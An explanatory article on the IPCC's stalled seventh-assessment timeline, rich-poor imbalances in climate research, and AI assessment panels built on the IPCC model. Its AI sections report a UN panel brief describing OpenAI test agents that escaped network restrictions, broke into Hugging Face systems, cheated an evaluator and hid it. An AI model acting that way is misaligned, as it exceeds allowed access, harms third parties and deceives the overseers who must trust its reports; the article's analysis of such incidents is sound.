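Since January 2024 governments have been unable to agree on when the IPCC should publish the three main volumes of its seventh assessment. They set the schedules for the previous two assessments with little difficulty, according to Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is 'unprecedented' in IPCC history* (2025). Plenary meetings of all member governments in Istanbul, Sofia, Hangzhou, Lima, Bangkok and, in October 2026, Addis Ababa ended without agreement on the timeline.

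Most governments want all three volumes out in time for the global stocktake, which ends at a UN climate summit in late 2028. The stocktake reviews countries' collective progress under the Paris Agreement. India, Saudi Arabia, Russia, Kenya and others want more time, arguing partly that a fast schedule would make it harder for developing countries to take part. India has also called the stocktake "extraneous" to the IPCC. Lisa Schipper, who helped write the previous assessment, told Carbon Brief that refusing to set a deadline was a "clear tactic" for playing down the science. Lindsey Fielder-Cook, who observed the Lima talks for the Quakers, thought the countries had genuine concerns but that some of their practical objections hid other motives.

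In Addis Ababa the delegates narrowed seven proposals to four, which Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, sets out:

| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Cutting emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

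Saudi Arabia and Russia preferred the third option. The options differ less than you might expect from the dispute. Under all four, only the physical science volume would be ready by June 2028, when the stocktake's technical phase, in which experts go through the evidence, ends. Under options 1 and 4, the other two volumes would still be ready before the final summit.

The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, suspended the session on October 16 after time ran out. He called it a "profound disappointment," according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). Skea had warned in April that the volumes could appear by the end of 2028 only if governments chose a schedule before the end of 2026.

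Consensus has worked better for science than for scheduling, probably for two reasons. In an approval session, the authors can tell a delegate that the evidence does not support a change, but no evidence can settle a publication date. Delegates who cannot agree on a sentence can also delete it and still have a report. If they cannot agree on a schedule, the disagreement causes delay, which does little harm to a country that wanted a later date.

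Under the consensus rule, even a large majority cannot force a decision. In Bangkok, governments could not even approve the minutes of three earlier meetings, because some wanted the minutes to record which countries had supported which positions. India replied that the number of countries speaking on each side does not matter under consensus, according to *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026) by Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service with access to the closed sessions.

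The IPCC's principles allow governments that cannot reach consensus on a procedural question to decide it under the WMO's regulations, which provide for votes. They have not done so for the schedule, perhaps because a majority that forced one through would later need the outvoted countries to consent to every line of the summaries.

### The US withdrawal and the 2027 budget

In February 2025 the Trump administration kept the US delegation away from the Hangzhou meeting, and NASA ended a contract for staff who supported Working Group III. In January 2026 President Trump ordered a withdrawal from 66 international organizations, including the IPCC. American scientists can still be authors, and US universities formed an alliance to nominate them. The deadlock over the schedule began a year before Trump returned to office, so the withdrawal did not cause it.

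It did put the IPCC's finances under significant pressure, according to Table.Media's *IPCC* (2026). Carbon Brief calculates that the United States has provided 30 percent of all direct contributions since 1988. The United States gave nothing in the first half of 2025, when the IPCC's trust fund received 1.2 million Swiss francs and spent 2.9 million. The fund had started that year with 17.8 million, so the IPCC still had money, but the most expensive part of the assessment was yet to come.

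The schedule dispute then spread to the budget. Paying for a particular authors' meeting in 2027 can imply a publication date, so some countries objected to budget items that seemed to favor the faster timetable. The Chilean delegate Fabrice Lambert pointed out in Carbon Brief's December *Q&A* (2026) on the negotiations that without an approved budget, the IPCC's office could not have spent even the money it had.

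Governments met online from December 1 and reached a budget deal early on December 4. It provides about 9.4 million francs for 2027, down from a revised 11.3 million for 2026, according to El Folio's *El IPCC aprueba fondos para 2027 y deja su informe sin fecha* (2026). Some authors' meetings and the preparations for the final synthesis report still need separate approval. Skea called the deal a "severe compromise." The IPCC announced in a press release that work on all its planned reports could continue. Robert Vautard, a co-chair of Working Group I, called this "misleading" because the conditions would be so difficult (Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026)). Governments postponed the decision on the schedule until a meeting in Singapore in March 2027, which is later than Skea had said they needed to decide.

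Scientists have kept working through all this. In Hangzhou, governments agreed on outlines for the three volumes, and the IPCC chose the authors by August 2025. In Lima, governments let the authors continue under a plan that covered only 2026, although Skea had called planning one year at a time the "worst option." All three author teams held their first joint meeting in December 2025. By the middle of 2026, all three had made progress on their first drafts, the IPCC's deputy secretary told the Pacific news agency PINA.

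Smaller reports have moved faster. The IPCC plans to publish a special report on cities in March 2027, and experts have reviewed the first draft of a guide to measuring short-lived pollutants that affect the climate. Governments also settled a dispute over another guide, on removing carbon dioxide from the air, by dropping a chapter on removing it from oceans, lakes and rivers.

The people writing the main volumes still do not know how long they have volunteered for. In November 2026 some of them published an open letter about the funding and the missing schedule, as Berwyn (2026) reported in *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit*.

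## The imbalance between rich and poor countries in climate research

Several of the governments holding up the IPCC's schedule argue that a faster one would shut out developing countries. Poorer countries have far less influence on climate research than their populations would suggest. But a later deadline may do little to help them, because most of the obstacles they face arise long before anyone starts writing an IPCC report.

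### Who writes the reports

In 1990, 10 percent of the IPCC's authors worked at institutions in the global south. By the sixth assessment, the share had reached 38 percent, as Tandon (2025) reports in *IPCC's special report on cities is its first with majority-women authorship team*. Tandon defines the global south as Africa, Latin America, Asia without Japan, and Oceania without Australia and New Zealand, which together have 84 percent of the world's people.

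The IPCC appointed 664 experts in August 2025, and the share from poorer countries depends on the counting method. The first two rows below come from Tandon's work, including Tandon (2025), *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south*. The third is the IPCC's own count, which also includes "economies in transition," mostly former communist countries.

| Way of counting | First assessment | Sixth assessment | Seventh assessment |
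|---|---|---|---|
| Works in the global south | 10% | 38% | 42% |
| Citizen of a global south country | – | – | 50% |
| From a developing country or economy in transition | – | 44% | 51% |

All three counts group Saudi Arabia and Singapore with Chad. Countries that the World Bank classes as low or lower-middle income have about half the world's people, but Standring's *Participant Diversity* reports that they supplied only 14 percent of the sixth assessment's authors. Africa has almost a fifth of the world's population and about 70 of the new authors, while Britain has 59.

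*Who Participates in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and Why* (Kandlikar and Zerriffi, 2011) found that 45 percent of countries, all of them developing, had supplied no authors to the panel's first four assessments.

### Passport, workplace and training

Authors don't always work in their country of citizenship. Of the 59 new authors at British institutions, 28 are citizens of other countries, including Kenya and Chile. Nine of the 29 Indian citizens work outside India. Saudi institutions have 13 authors, one of them an employee of the oil company Saudi Aramco, but only five of the new authors are Saudi citizens.

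The energy analyst Yamina Saheb was born in Algeria, lives in Paris and has Algerian and French nationality. French officials warned her that competition for France's nominations would be very tough, so she applied through Algeria, with French support, and became an author of the IPCC's 2022 mitigation volume. Tandon (2023) tells her story in *How the diversity of IPCC authors has changed over three decades*. Saheb counts as a global south author by citizenship but a northern one by workplace.

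In 2016 Esteve Corbera and colleagues published a study of the CVs of the people who wrote the IPCC's 2014 volume on mitigation. Most had trained in the United States or Britain, though they officially represented a much wider range of countries. The researchers doubted that choosing authors from more countries would add as many new viewpoints as people hoped. In *Who writes international climate change reports?*, Corbera suggests that the shortage of authors trained in the global South may be a structural problem that the IPCC cannot fix.

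People with the same training can still differ in what they know, though. A Kenyan agronomist with a British doctorate may know things about Kenyan farms that a British colleague does not. The study gives good reason to distrust the headline percentages, but it can't show how much these authors' views overlap.

### Money, models and journals

The IPCC assesses published research, so people who have published a lot are more likely to become authors, and their work makes up much of what the chapters assess. Publishing a lot takes money. *Funding flows for climate change research on Africa* (Overland, Fossum Sagbakken and colleagues, 2021) traces this funding using a database of 4.5 million research grants made between 1990 and 2020.

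Overland and colleagues first searched titles and abstracts for a climate term and the name of an African country or region, which gave 2,319 projects. Five people then spent three weeks reading the titles and abstracts and removing false matches, which cut the estimated total funding from more than $1.2 billion to $620 million. They conclude that at most 3.8 percent of the world's climate research money went to African topics.

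Institutions in Europe and North America received 78 percent of that money, and African institutions received 14.5 percent. British, European and American funders often require an institution from their own country to lead a project, which also lets that institution choose the research questions. Across Africa, the amount of research money spent on a country was almost unrelated to its vulnerability to climate change, with a correlation of 0.09.

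Only one of the 521 funders in the database is African, so the study may miss some local funding. Overland and colleagues think the omission is small because most African governments spend little on research. Publication records also show an imbalance. Research Professional News' *Less than half of research papers had African authors* reports that only 42 percent of papers on African climate had an author from an African institution.

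Few developing countries have their own global climate model. China has several, but India did not enter one in CMIP until the sixth phase, and African researchers rely almost entirely on models built elsewhere. They can download the results for free, but the people who build a model decide which errors to fix first, and they may be satisfied with a model that simulates West African rainfall poorly.

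Authors from poorer countries face further obstacles once they join the IPCC. It works in English, and Saheb told Tandon that people who publish in other languages are "out" because nobody knows their work. Many journals charge subscriptions that poorer universities can't afford. Authors also work unpaid, usually on top of a full-time job. Emilio Lèbre La Rovere, a Brazilian who worked on three assessments, used to joke that climate change was his hobby, since no Brazilian source paid him for it.

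In an IPCC survey answered by 533 contributors, 55 percent named lack of time as a barrier. Only 65 percent agreed that people from developing countries were able to contribute fully. Two thirds of those asked did not reply, so the figures are a rough guide. *Adverse Climate*, an essay by IPCC authors about the sixth assessment, describes similar barriers from their own experience.

### Who owns the oceans' share of the carbon?

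The imbalance matters partly because authors from different countries can reach different conclusions. They would probably agree on the physics of infrared radiation, but two disputes in the 1990s showed that they can disagree about who caused the warming and how much the damage costs.

In 1990 the World Resources Institute, a research group in Washington, ranked countries by their net contribution to global warming and put Brazil, China and India in the top five. Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain of the Centre for Science and Environment in New Delhi attacked the ranking in *Global Warming in an Unequal World: A Case of Environmental Colonialism* (1991).

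Agarwal and Narain objected mainly to how the institute had credited countries for the carbon dioxide that oceans and forests absorb, which is roughly half of what people emit. The institute had divided the credit in proportion to each country's emissions, so the largest polluters got the most. Agarwal and Narain divided it equally among the world's people instead.

Suppose two countries have the same population. One emits 90 units and the other 10, and nature absorbs 50:

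| | Rich country | Poor country |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions | 90 | 10 |
| Net emissions, credit in proportion to emissions | 90 − 45 = 45 | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| Net emissions, equal credit per person | 90 − 25 = 65 | 10 − 25 = −15 |

Under the first method, the poor country causes a tenth of the buildup. Under the second, it causes none and has spare credit, which Agarwal and Narain thought it should be able to sell. They also objected to treating methane from a subsistence farmer's rice field like carbon dioxide from a rich person's car, because the farmer needs the rice to survive.

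The institute had a partial answer, since methane traps heat whatever the reason for emitting it, and a record of where gases come from has to include every source. But no measurement can settle how much of the carbon dioxide absorbed by the oceans to credit to each country. The institute had made an ethical choice and presented it as accounting, and it took two researchers in Delhi, Agarwal and Narain, to point this out. Their own proposal of equal shares per person was also an ethical choice, but they said so openly.

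### The price of a life in 1995

A similar argument broke out inside the IPCC during the second assessment. A chapter led by the British economist David Pearce reviewed estimates of the damage from doubled carbon dioxide. To include deaths in the same total as lost crops and flooded land, the economists who made the estimates had valued each death at about $1.5 million in rich countries and about $150,000 in the poorest.

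This greatly changes the total. If warming killed 10,000 people in rich countries and 100,000 in poor ones, the two losses would come out equal:

10,000 × $1.5 million = $15 billion

100,000 × $150,000 = $15 billion

If every life were given the higher value, the deaths in poor countries would count as $150 billion. Aubrey Meyer of the Global Commons Institute, a small campaign group in London, publicized the figures, and India's environment minister, Kamal Nath, rejected them. Governments could not agree on the summary in July 1995 and finished it only in October. The final text said there was no consensus on how to value lives or add them up across countries. Pearce refused to rewrite the chapter.

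The economists replied that they were not judging anyone's worth. Such values come from studies of how much money people give up to avoid small risks, for instance by turning down the higher wages of dangerous jobs, and poorer people can afford to give up less. A government deciding how much of its citizens' money to spend on safer roads has good reason to use local values.

But someone who drives a car in Ohio and raises the risk of flooding in Bangladesh is imposing that risk on other people, so what Bangladeshis can afford to pay to avoid it seems the wrong measure. Pearce and two colleagues, Samuel Fankhauser and Richard Tol, partly accepted this in a 1997 paper on weighting damage by income. In its simplest form:

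weight = average income ÷ the victim's income

Losses can be weighted by income, so that if poor people have a tenth of the income of rich people, their losses count ten times as much. A death then has the same value in both places, between $150,000 and $1.5 million. The calculation treats lives equally only if someone chooses to apply these weights. Governments from poorer countries noticed that nobody had, and they could press the point because the summary needed their consent.

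### Unequal growth in the IPCC's scenarios

A similar dispute continues over the scenarios in the IPCC's mitigation volume. Researchers produce them with integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, energy and land use with a simple climate model. These models usually calculate the cheapest way to limit warming. Saheb objects that the south stays poor and the north stays rich in them (The Intercept, 2022).

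Tejal Kanitkar and colleagues in India examined 556 scenarios from the sixth assessment. In a 2024 paper they reported that regions with about 60 percent of the world's people still had below-average incomes in 2050. That finding alone proves little, because some regions will always be below average unless all incomes are equal. Even fast growth takes a long time to close a large gap. If a poor region starts at $2,000 per person and grows 5 percent a year, while a rich one starts at $40,000 and grows 1 percent, their incomes after 30 years are:

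$2,000 × 1.05³⁰ = about $8,600

$40,000 × 1.01³⁰ = about $53,900

The poor region becomes more than four times richer, but the rich region still has six times its income. "Stays poor" is too strong here. Kanitkar's team has a stronger case on energy, because they found that large gaps in consumption also remained. A scenario can meet its climate target partly because it assumes that Africans and South Asians will go on using little energy.

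CarbonCopy's *Between urgency and inclusion* describes a separate study of 350 scenarios from five models. The study found that least-cost pathways often rely on new forests and fuel crops, which places much of the burden on developing regions because land is cheap there.

Modelers answer that a scenario shows where emissions cuts are cheapest, not who should pay for them, so rich countries could pay for forests in Africa. The growth assumptions also come from a separate set of storylines, and in some of these poor countries catch up quickly. The IPCC's 2022 summary stated that most of the scenarios made no explicit assumptions about fairness between countries.

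The first answer is weaker because the money does not reliably arrive. Rich countries promised developing ones $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020 but reached that level two years late. Leaving out fairness also affects how some of the models work. A model that maximizes the world's total welfare normally transfers money from rich regions to poor ones, because an extra dollar helps a poor person more. To prevent this, modelers often use Negishi weights, which give a region more weight the higher its income and so do the opposite of the 1997 correction.

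Modelers use the weights for a practical reason. Without them, the policies the model produces would include an enormous transfer of wealth unrelated to climate, and no government would use the result. But a model with these weights takes today's distribution of income as given, and a delegate would have trouble discovering that from the summary.

### What the IPCC has tried

The IPCC noticed the problem early, and in 1989 it set up a special committee on developing countries under Jean Ripert, who later chaired the treaty talks. The committee blamed poor information and communication, weak institutions, and a shortage of people and money. It disbanded after the first assessment, and authors were still describing the same obstacles to Tandon more than thirty years later.

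Since then the IPCC has set rules on who takes part. Each working group has two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. There is no overall quota for authors by nationality, but every chapter team should include at least one person from a developing country, and normally two or more. The IPCC also pays for these authors to travel to meetings. Valérie Masson-Delmotte, who co-chaired the physical science group for the sixth assessment, hired a company to train authors in working across cultures after seeing some of them wait politely to speak and never get a turn.

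Other programs aim to prepare new authors. The IPCC put its share of the 2007 Nobel Peace Prize money toward scholarships for doctoral students from developing countries. A network called START has trained researchers in Africa and Asia since 1992. For the seventh assessment, 57 early-career "chapter scientists" from 28 countries in the global south will assist the author teams, with money from the Wellcome Trust (ICTP's *Global climate excellence*). The American Geophysical Union has given all the new authors free access to its 24 journals, as EnviroNews Nigeria reports, and Skea has asked other publishers to do the same.

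The share of authors working in the global south has quadrupled since 1990, but it is unclear how much these measures contributed, because China, India and Brazil also built up their own research and lobbied for places. Standring warns that numerical targets can become a formality, met with authors who count as southern but belong to northern networks. Some co-chairs deliberately include people with fewer publications so that they can learn the work. This seems more likely to produce future lead authors than another rule about percentages, but it means that already overworked teams have to teach as well as write.

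Having more authors from a country can also give its government more influence. Crippa and Bayer (2026) argue in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports* that shared nationality between authors and governments can bias the text. If so, drawing authors from more countries may partly protect against this bias, since no single government would share a nationality with many of them.

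### Would a later deadline be fairer?

Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reported from Lima that governments on both sides of the schedule dispute cited the need to include more people from developing countries.

In Bangkok in March 2026, India proposed finishing the physical science volume in 2028 and the other two in 2029. It wanted governments to have enough time for each review and authors to have enough time to absorb the comments, with no reviews back to back or during UN climate meetings. China and Kenya supported these principles, according to Bomzan (2026), *IPCC's AR7 timeline impasse persists over 'science' versus 'politics' divide*.

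Small island states and the least developed countries group mostly want all three volumes in 2028, in time for the global stocktake (Basu, 2026, *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*). A Pacific climate envoy told Carbon Brief that the delay was a "travesty," because people at home needed the science to save lives. Youba Sokona of Mali, a former IPCC vice-chair and a prominent voice for developing countries, has also called for a faster schedule.

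The poorest countries do not all agree, however. Angola, Burundi and Tanzania, all among the least developed countries, joined India and Saudi Arabia in Bangkok in supporting a task group to work on the schedule. Nepal and Haiti joined the small island states and European countries in opposing it. The dispute was about procedure, so it doesn't prove which dates each country wanted, but the split makes it hard for either camp to claim to speak for the poorest countries.

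India's argument for more time is strongest for government reviews. A ministry with three climate specialists can't read thousands of pages as fast as one with fifty, and in small countries the same people may be writing and reviewing. More time would also allow more research from poorer countries to be published before the cutoff.

The argument for a later schedule is weaker on authorship, because the IPCC has already chosen the authors. The fastest and slowest timetables now under discussion differ by nine or ten months for the later volumes, and a delay of that length won't fund salaries or give researchers access to journals. Funding extra reviewers in small ministries would meet much of the concern without changing the date. Saudi Arabia and Russia, which also want a later schedule, can already afford reviewers.

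The resumed session of December 2026 shut out more poor countries than either timetable would. It was held online, although more than 30 African countries had written to the IPCC beforehand about unreliable electricity and internet, time differences and a lack of suitable rooms. Hamid Abakar Souleymane, a negotiator for Chad, told Carbon Brief that fewer than ten African countries managed to take part.

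Online meetings during the pandemic had also cut off some authors, while the IPCC saved money on travel, according to The Intercept. This time governments were settling the 2027 budget by consensus, and countries that could not connect had no chance to object. At the Bangkok session, Singapore had suggested inviting written submissions on the schedule, partly for absent governments, but the session ended without adopting any plan.

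## Panels that assess AI on the IPCC's pattern

Politicians and company executives have been calling for an "IPCC for AI" since 2018. The International AI Safety Report, which a group of governments requested in 2023, now does something close to that job, as does a United Nations panel whose members took office in February 2026. Both assess existing research and leave policy to governments, as the IPCC does, but neither requires governments to approve its text.

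### Proposals since 2018

President Emmanuel Macron of France called for an IPCC for artificial intelligence in March 2018, and that December France and Canada announced an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. They wanted to copy the IPCC's mix of scientists and governments. The Trump administration did not join at first, partly because officials feared the panel would slow the technology down. The panel started in June 2020 as the Global Partnership on AI, with 15 members. Its working groups ran projects on subjects such as data and the future of work, but the partnership never produced regular assessments of the whole field. In 2024 it merged with the AI work of the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries.

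In October 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the AI company Inflection, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, proposed a new expert panel on AI in the *Financial Times*. They and several others, including Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published a longer plan for an International Panel on AI Safety. It would regularly assess what AI could do and what might come next, but would not do research or recommend policy. Unlike the IPCC, it would have been run by computer scientists and had no diplomats. Executives had an obvious interest in a body that could advise governments but not regulate companies, although the IPCC cannot regulate anyone either.

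*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, an August 2024 Carnegie paper by Hadrien Pouget and colleagues, proposed two bodies. A UN process would cover many subjects and include most countries, while independent scientists would keep writing a narrower, deeper report on the risks of advanced AI. This is roughly what happened. A month later, the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI recommended a scientific panel, and in the Global Digital Compact, governments promised to create one.

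While governments were negotiating the details, *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggested keeping political approval but removing the veto. An advisory council could amend a report's wording if two thirds of its members agreed to each change. The council would try to approve the final text by consensus and, if that failed, by a two-thirds vote. Governments did not adopt this idea.

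### The International AI Safety Report

Governments requested this report in November 2023 at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England. Britain chose Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, as chair. An interim version came out in May 2024, and the first full edition, with contributions from 96 experts, followed in January 2025.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), the second edition, drew on more than 100 experts. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the European Union each nominated one person to an advisory panel, but the experts had full discretion over the content. Contributors also came from industry and civil society, according to the Australian Government's web page *International AI safety report 2026* (2025, since updated). The report covers only general-purpose AI, systems that can do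 many kinds of task, so its scope is much narrower than the UN panel's.

The writers leave some disputes open. The 2025 edition described three views among experts on the possibility that people lose control of AI systems: some found it implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest chance but thought it severe enough to deserve attention. Describing the disagreement is more informative than a vague sentence everyone can accept, but it leaves officials to decide which experts to believe.

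The 2025 edition was out of date before it appeared. The writers stopped work on December 5, 2024, and later that month OpenAI announced that its o3 model had done far better than earlier models on hard tests of programming and reasoning. Bengio had to add a note about the results. The team then began publishing short updates between editions. The first, in October 2025, covered new capabilities. The second, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), came six weeks later and covered technical safeguards and risk management. The 2026 edition followed in February, in time for a summit in India.

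### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), adopted without a vote in August, created a panel of 40 people who serve for three years in their personal capacity. They must produce one report a year, which may inform policy but not prescribe it, and can add "thematic briefs". The panel's scope excludes military uses of AI. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and the two co-chairs must come from one developed and one developing country.

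More than 2,600 people applied. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates, according to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, and the Secretary-General sent the Assembly a single list of 40 names. Counted by the UN's regional groups, they are:

| Regional group | Members |
|---|---|
| Western Europe and others (including the United States, Canada, Israel, Türkiye and Australia) | 15 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 10 |
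| Africa | 8 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | 3 |

Africa has a fifth of the seats, about twice its share of the IPCC's newest authors. But the UN lists members by nationality, and here too some work in other countries. Hoda Heidari, listed under Iran, works at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and Rita Orji, listed under Nigeria, works at Dalhousie University in Canada.

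In February 2026, the United States demanded a recorded vote on the list of proposed panel members, calling the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence," according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian member, who it said managed a large state-owned bank. Under the IPCC's consensus rule, either country's objection could have blocked all 40 appointments.

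The panel first met in March 2026, elected Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs, and published a preliminary report on July 1. By then it had met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warned that AI was improving faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern it. It also reported that the United States had 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China 15 percent. It said it could not yet draw confident conclusions on some subjects, such as AI's effect on jobs and whether AI makes whole economies more productive.

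Critics mostly objected to what the panel had left out. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, complained that the panel's definition of AI does not mention the people who build the systems. That criticism is fair to the definition but less fair to the whole report, where the panel says that private firms make many of the decisions about training, safeguards and release. A writer for Tech Policy Press praised the panel for discussing how few companies control AI but faulted it for recommending no reforms, although governments had told it not to prescribe policy.

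In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. It examined tests at OpenAI between May and July in which AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped network restrictions and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide the cheating. The panel reviewed safety practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options, again without recommending any.

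### The rules side by side

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | Elected scientific leaders, mostly from government nominees | The chair's team chooses writers, and governments nominate advisers | The Secretary-General proposes a list and the General Assembly appoints it |
| Who approves the text | Governments, line by line for the summary | The experts | The panel's members |
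| How often it reports | A full assessment every six or seven years, with special reports in between | About once a year, with short updates | Once a year, with briefs when needed |
| Evidence | Mainly research accepted by journals before a set date | Published research, including work that journals have not reviewed | Existing research and company disclosures, except on military uses |
| Companies | Employees can be authors | Industry experts contribute | Four of the 40 members work mainly for large US technology firms |

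The last figure comes from the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Its author, Tony Oweke, had negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries. Oweke recalls that those countries wanted governments to have some say in how the panel ran, while richer countries strongly opposed any way for governments to influence it. Everyone agreed that the panel should be protected from big technology companies.

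The governments that created the UN panel did not agree on how it should work. The IPCC's member governments adopt its procedures in plenary, but the UN resolution hardly mentions procedure. Britain asked the new panel members to decide how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish the rules. In July, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues argued in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026) that the panel had still not explained how it secured its independence. Members have promised not to take instructions from any government or other outside source. They must also declare their conflicts of interest, but the resolution does not require the UN to publish those declarations.

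The two AI bodies are also less separate than they look in the table. Bengio leads one and co-chairs the other, and the UN panel repeatedly cites the 2026 safety report, including for its central argument that governments may have to act before the evidence is clear. A minister should not treat agreement between the two bodies as two independent opinions, just as a climate scientist should not treat two models that share an atmosphere component as independent.

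### Can a panel keep up?

An IPCC assessment takes years. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. If that continued, the change between two reports would be:

growth = 2^(months between reports ÷ months per doubling)

| Time between reports | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
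|---|---|---|
| 6 years | About 1,250 times | About 260,000 times |
| 1 year | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |

The trend covers only some software tasks and may not last, so the first row is mainly a reason not to copy the IPCC's schedule. But the second row suggests that even a yearly report will often describe systems that newer ones have overtaken. Other subjects change more slowly, and a yearly report is probably frequent enough for some of them, such as who owns the computers.

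Short updates are the obvious way to keep up with events, and the UN panel's first brief came out about two months after the incident it described. The preliminary report could not have covered that incident, since the agents were still active when the panel published it. But faster publication leaves less time for review. IPCC authors answer tens of thousands of review comments, while the UN panel put off wider consultation with outside experts until after its preliminary report. That report refers to the members' "broad, but not unilateral, agreement," where they presumably meant "unanimous." Oweke notes that the briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

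Frequent publication also makes it easier to correct mistakes. The panel released the September brief as an "advance unedited version" and plans to post revised versions at the same address. The IPCC, by contrast, took about three years to withdraw its false date for the Himalayan glaciers. A panel that publishes quickly will probably make more such mistakes, and it should be judged partly on how fast it fixes them.

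### Evidence inside companies

Anyone with instruments can measure the atmosphere, and climate modeling groups put their results in a public archive. In AI, private companies produced 91 percent of notable models in 2025, according to the UN panel. The panel points out that companies design most of the safety tests for their own systems, and that government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share.

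A panel can respond by including people from the companies, as the ozone assessments included engineers from CFC makers. These members know what information to ask for, but their employers may not let them discuss it. Oweke doubts that the UN can shield the panel from influence while four members work for such firms, and notes that some of the firms have been accused of suppressing their employees' research. Leaving these experts out would remove the conflict of interest, but the panel would know even less about the most capable systems.

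The September brief is the best example so far of what a panel can do from outside. It describes a failure inside a company in some detail, using disclosures from OpenAI and Hugging Face and an investigation by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. That account depended on the companies' disclosures and on the failure involving a break-in at a second company, which would have been hard to keep quiet. Neither AI body can demand data, so an assessment might never mention a similar failure that stayed inside one laboratory. Joint testing of AI systems would do more about that problem than a better panel would.

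### Disagreement about the basics

The Charney panel could agree on a range for warming because its members accepted the same physics and argued mostly about clouds. AI researchers have no comparable theory of how a more capable system will behave. In the September brief, the UN panel reported that some experts consider human extinction plausible while others dismiss it as highly unlikely, and that nobody has a reliable estimate of the odds.

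The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI therefore gave no probability. It added in its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), that this uncertainty was not evidence that AI systems would stay controllable. This avoids the mistake the IPCC made with sea level in 2007, when readers took a missing number for good news. But officials still have to decide how much to spend on preventing a disaster, and the panel gives them little help. A table of the members' individual estimates, with their reasons, would be more useful than no figure.

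Some of the disagreement is about what the problem is. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do. The company gave them a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced its rules weakly. They think the panel shifted blame from the company to the software and treated the agents' written reasoning too much like human thought. For instance, the panel described agents that "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward to benefit the group.

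The critics are right that nobody needs a theory of machine motives to hold a company liable. But the two explanations are more compatible than they suggest, because if ordinary training leads agents to break rules and hide it, that is both a technical problem and the responsibility of whoever did the training. The UN panel acknowledged that OpenAI had neglected basic cybersecurity, and it discussed liability, though at less length than the critics wanted. Their complaint about the choice of incident is harder to answer, because the panel picks the subjects of its own briefs, whereas governments approve the outline of each IPCC report. A few panel members with strong views could therefore influence which dangers get attention.

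The "broad consensus" rule can also hide disagreements. The panel does not expect any member to endorse every point in its July report, but readers cannot tell which points a member rejected. Morse and colleagues had suggested publishing notes of dissent, which would have solved this with little extra work.

### Vetoes and disowned reports

Letting experts approve the text prevents governments from cutting material, as they did in 2014 when they removed country charts from an IPCC summary. But Bert Bolin thought government approval made it hard for governments to disown the IPCC's results, and expert approval gives up that advantage. The United States, which has the most computing power and many of the leading companies, told the Assembly that it would not "cede authority over AI" to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence.

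Bolin's argument now looks weaker, however. American delegates helped approve IPCC summaries for more than thirty years, and in January 2026 the president ordered a withdrawal anyway. Approval may make it embarrassing for a government to reject the science, but it can't stop a government that is willing to be embarrassed. For AI, it seems better to give up line-by-line approval, since a single objector could use it to delay a report until it was useless.

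Governments can still put pressure on the UN panel in other ways. It depends on voluntary contributions, and the only donors thanked in its July report are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropy. The Assembly can also reconsider the panel's terms when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in its session that begins in September 2027, before the members' appointments end in February 2029. If the panel offended enough governments, it could lose its mandate in that review.

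### Have the reports changed any decisions?

There is little evidence that the safety report or the UN panel has changed what governments do, though both time their work for large meetings. The safety report's editions came out shortly before summits in Paris and India, and the UN panel presented its findings at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "Do not wait" at the launch, according to the United Nations (2026).

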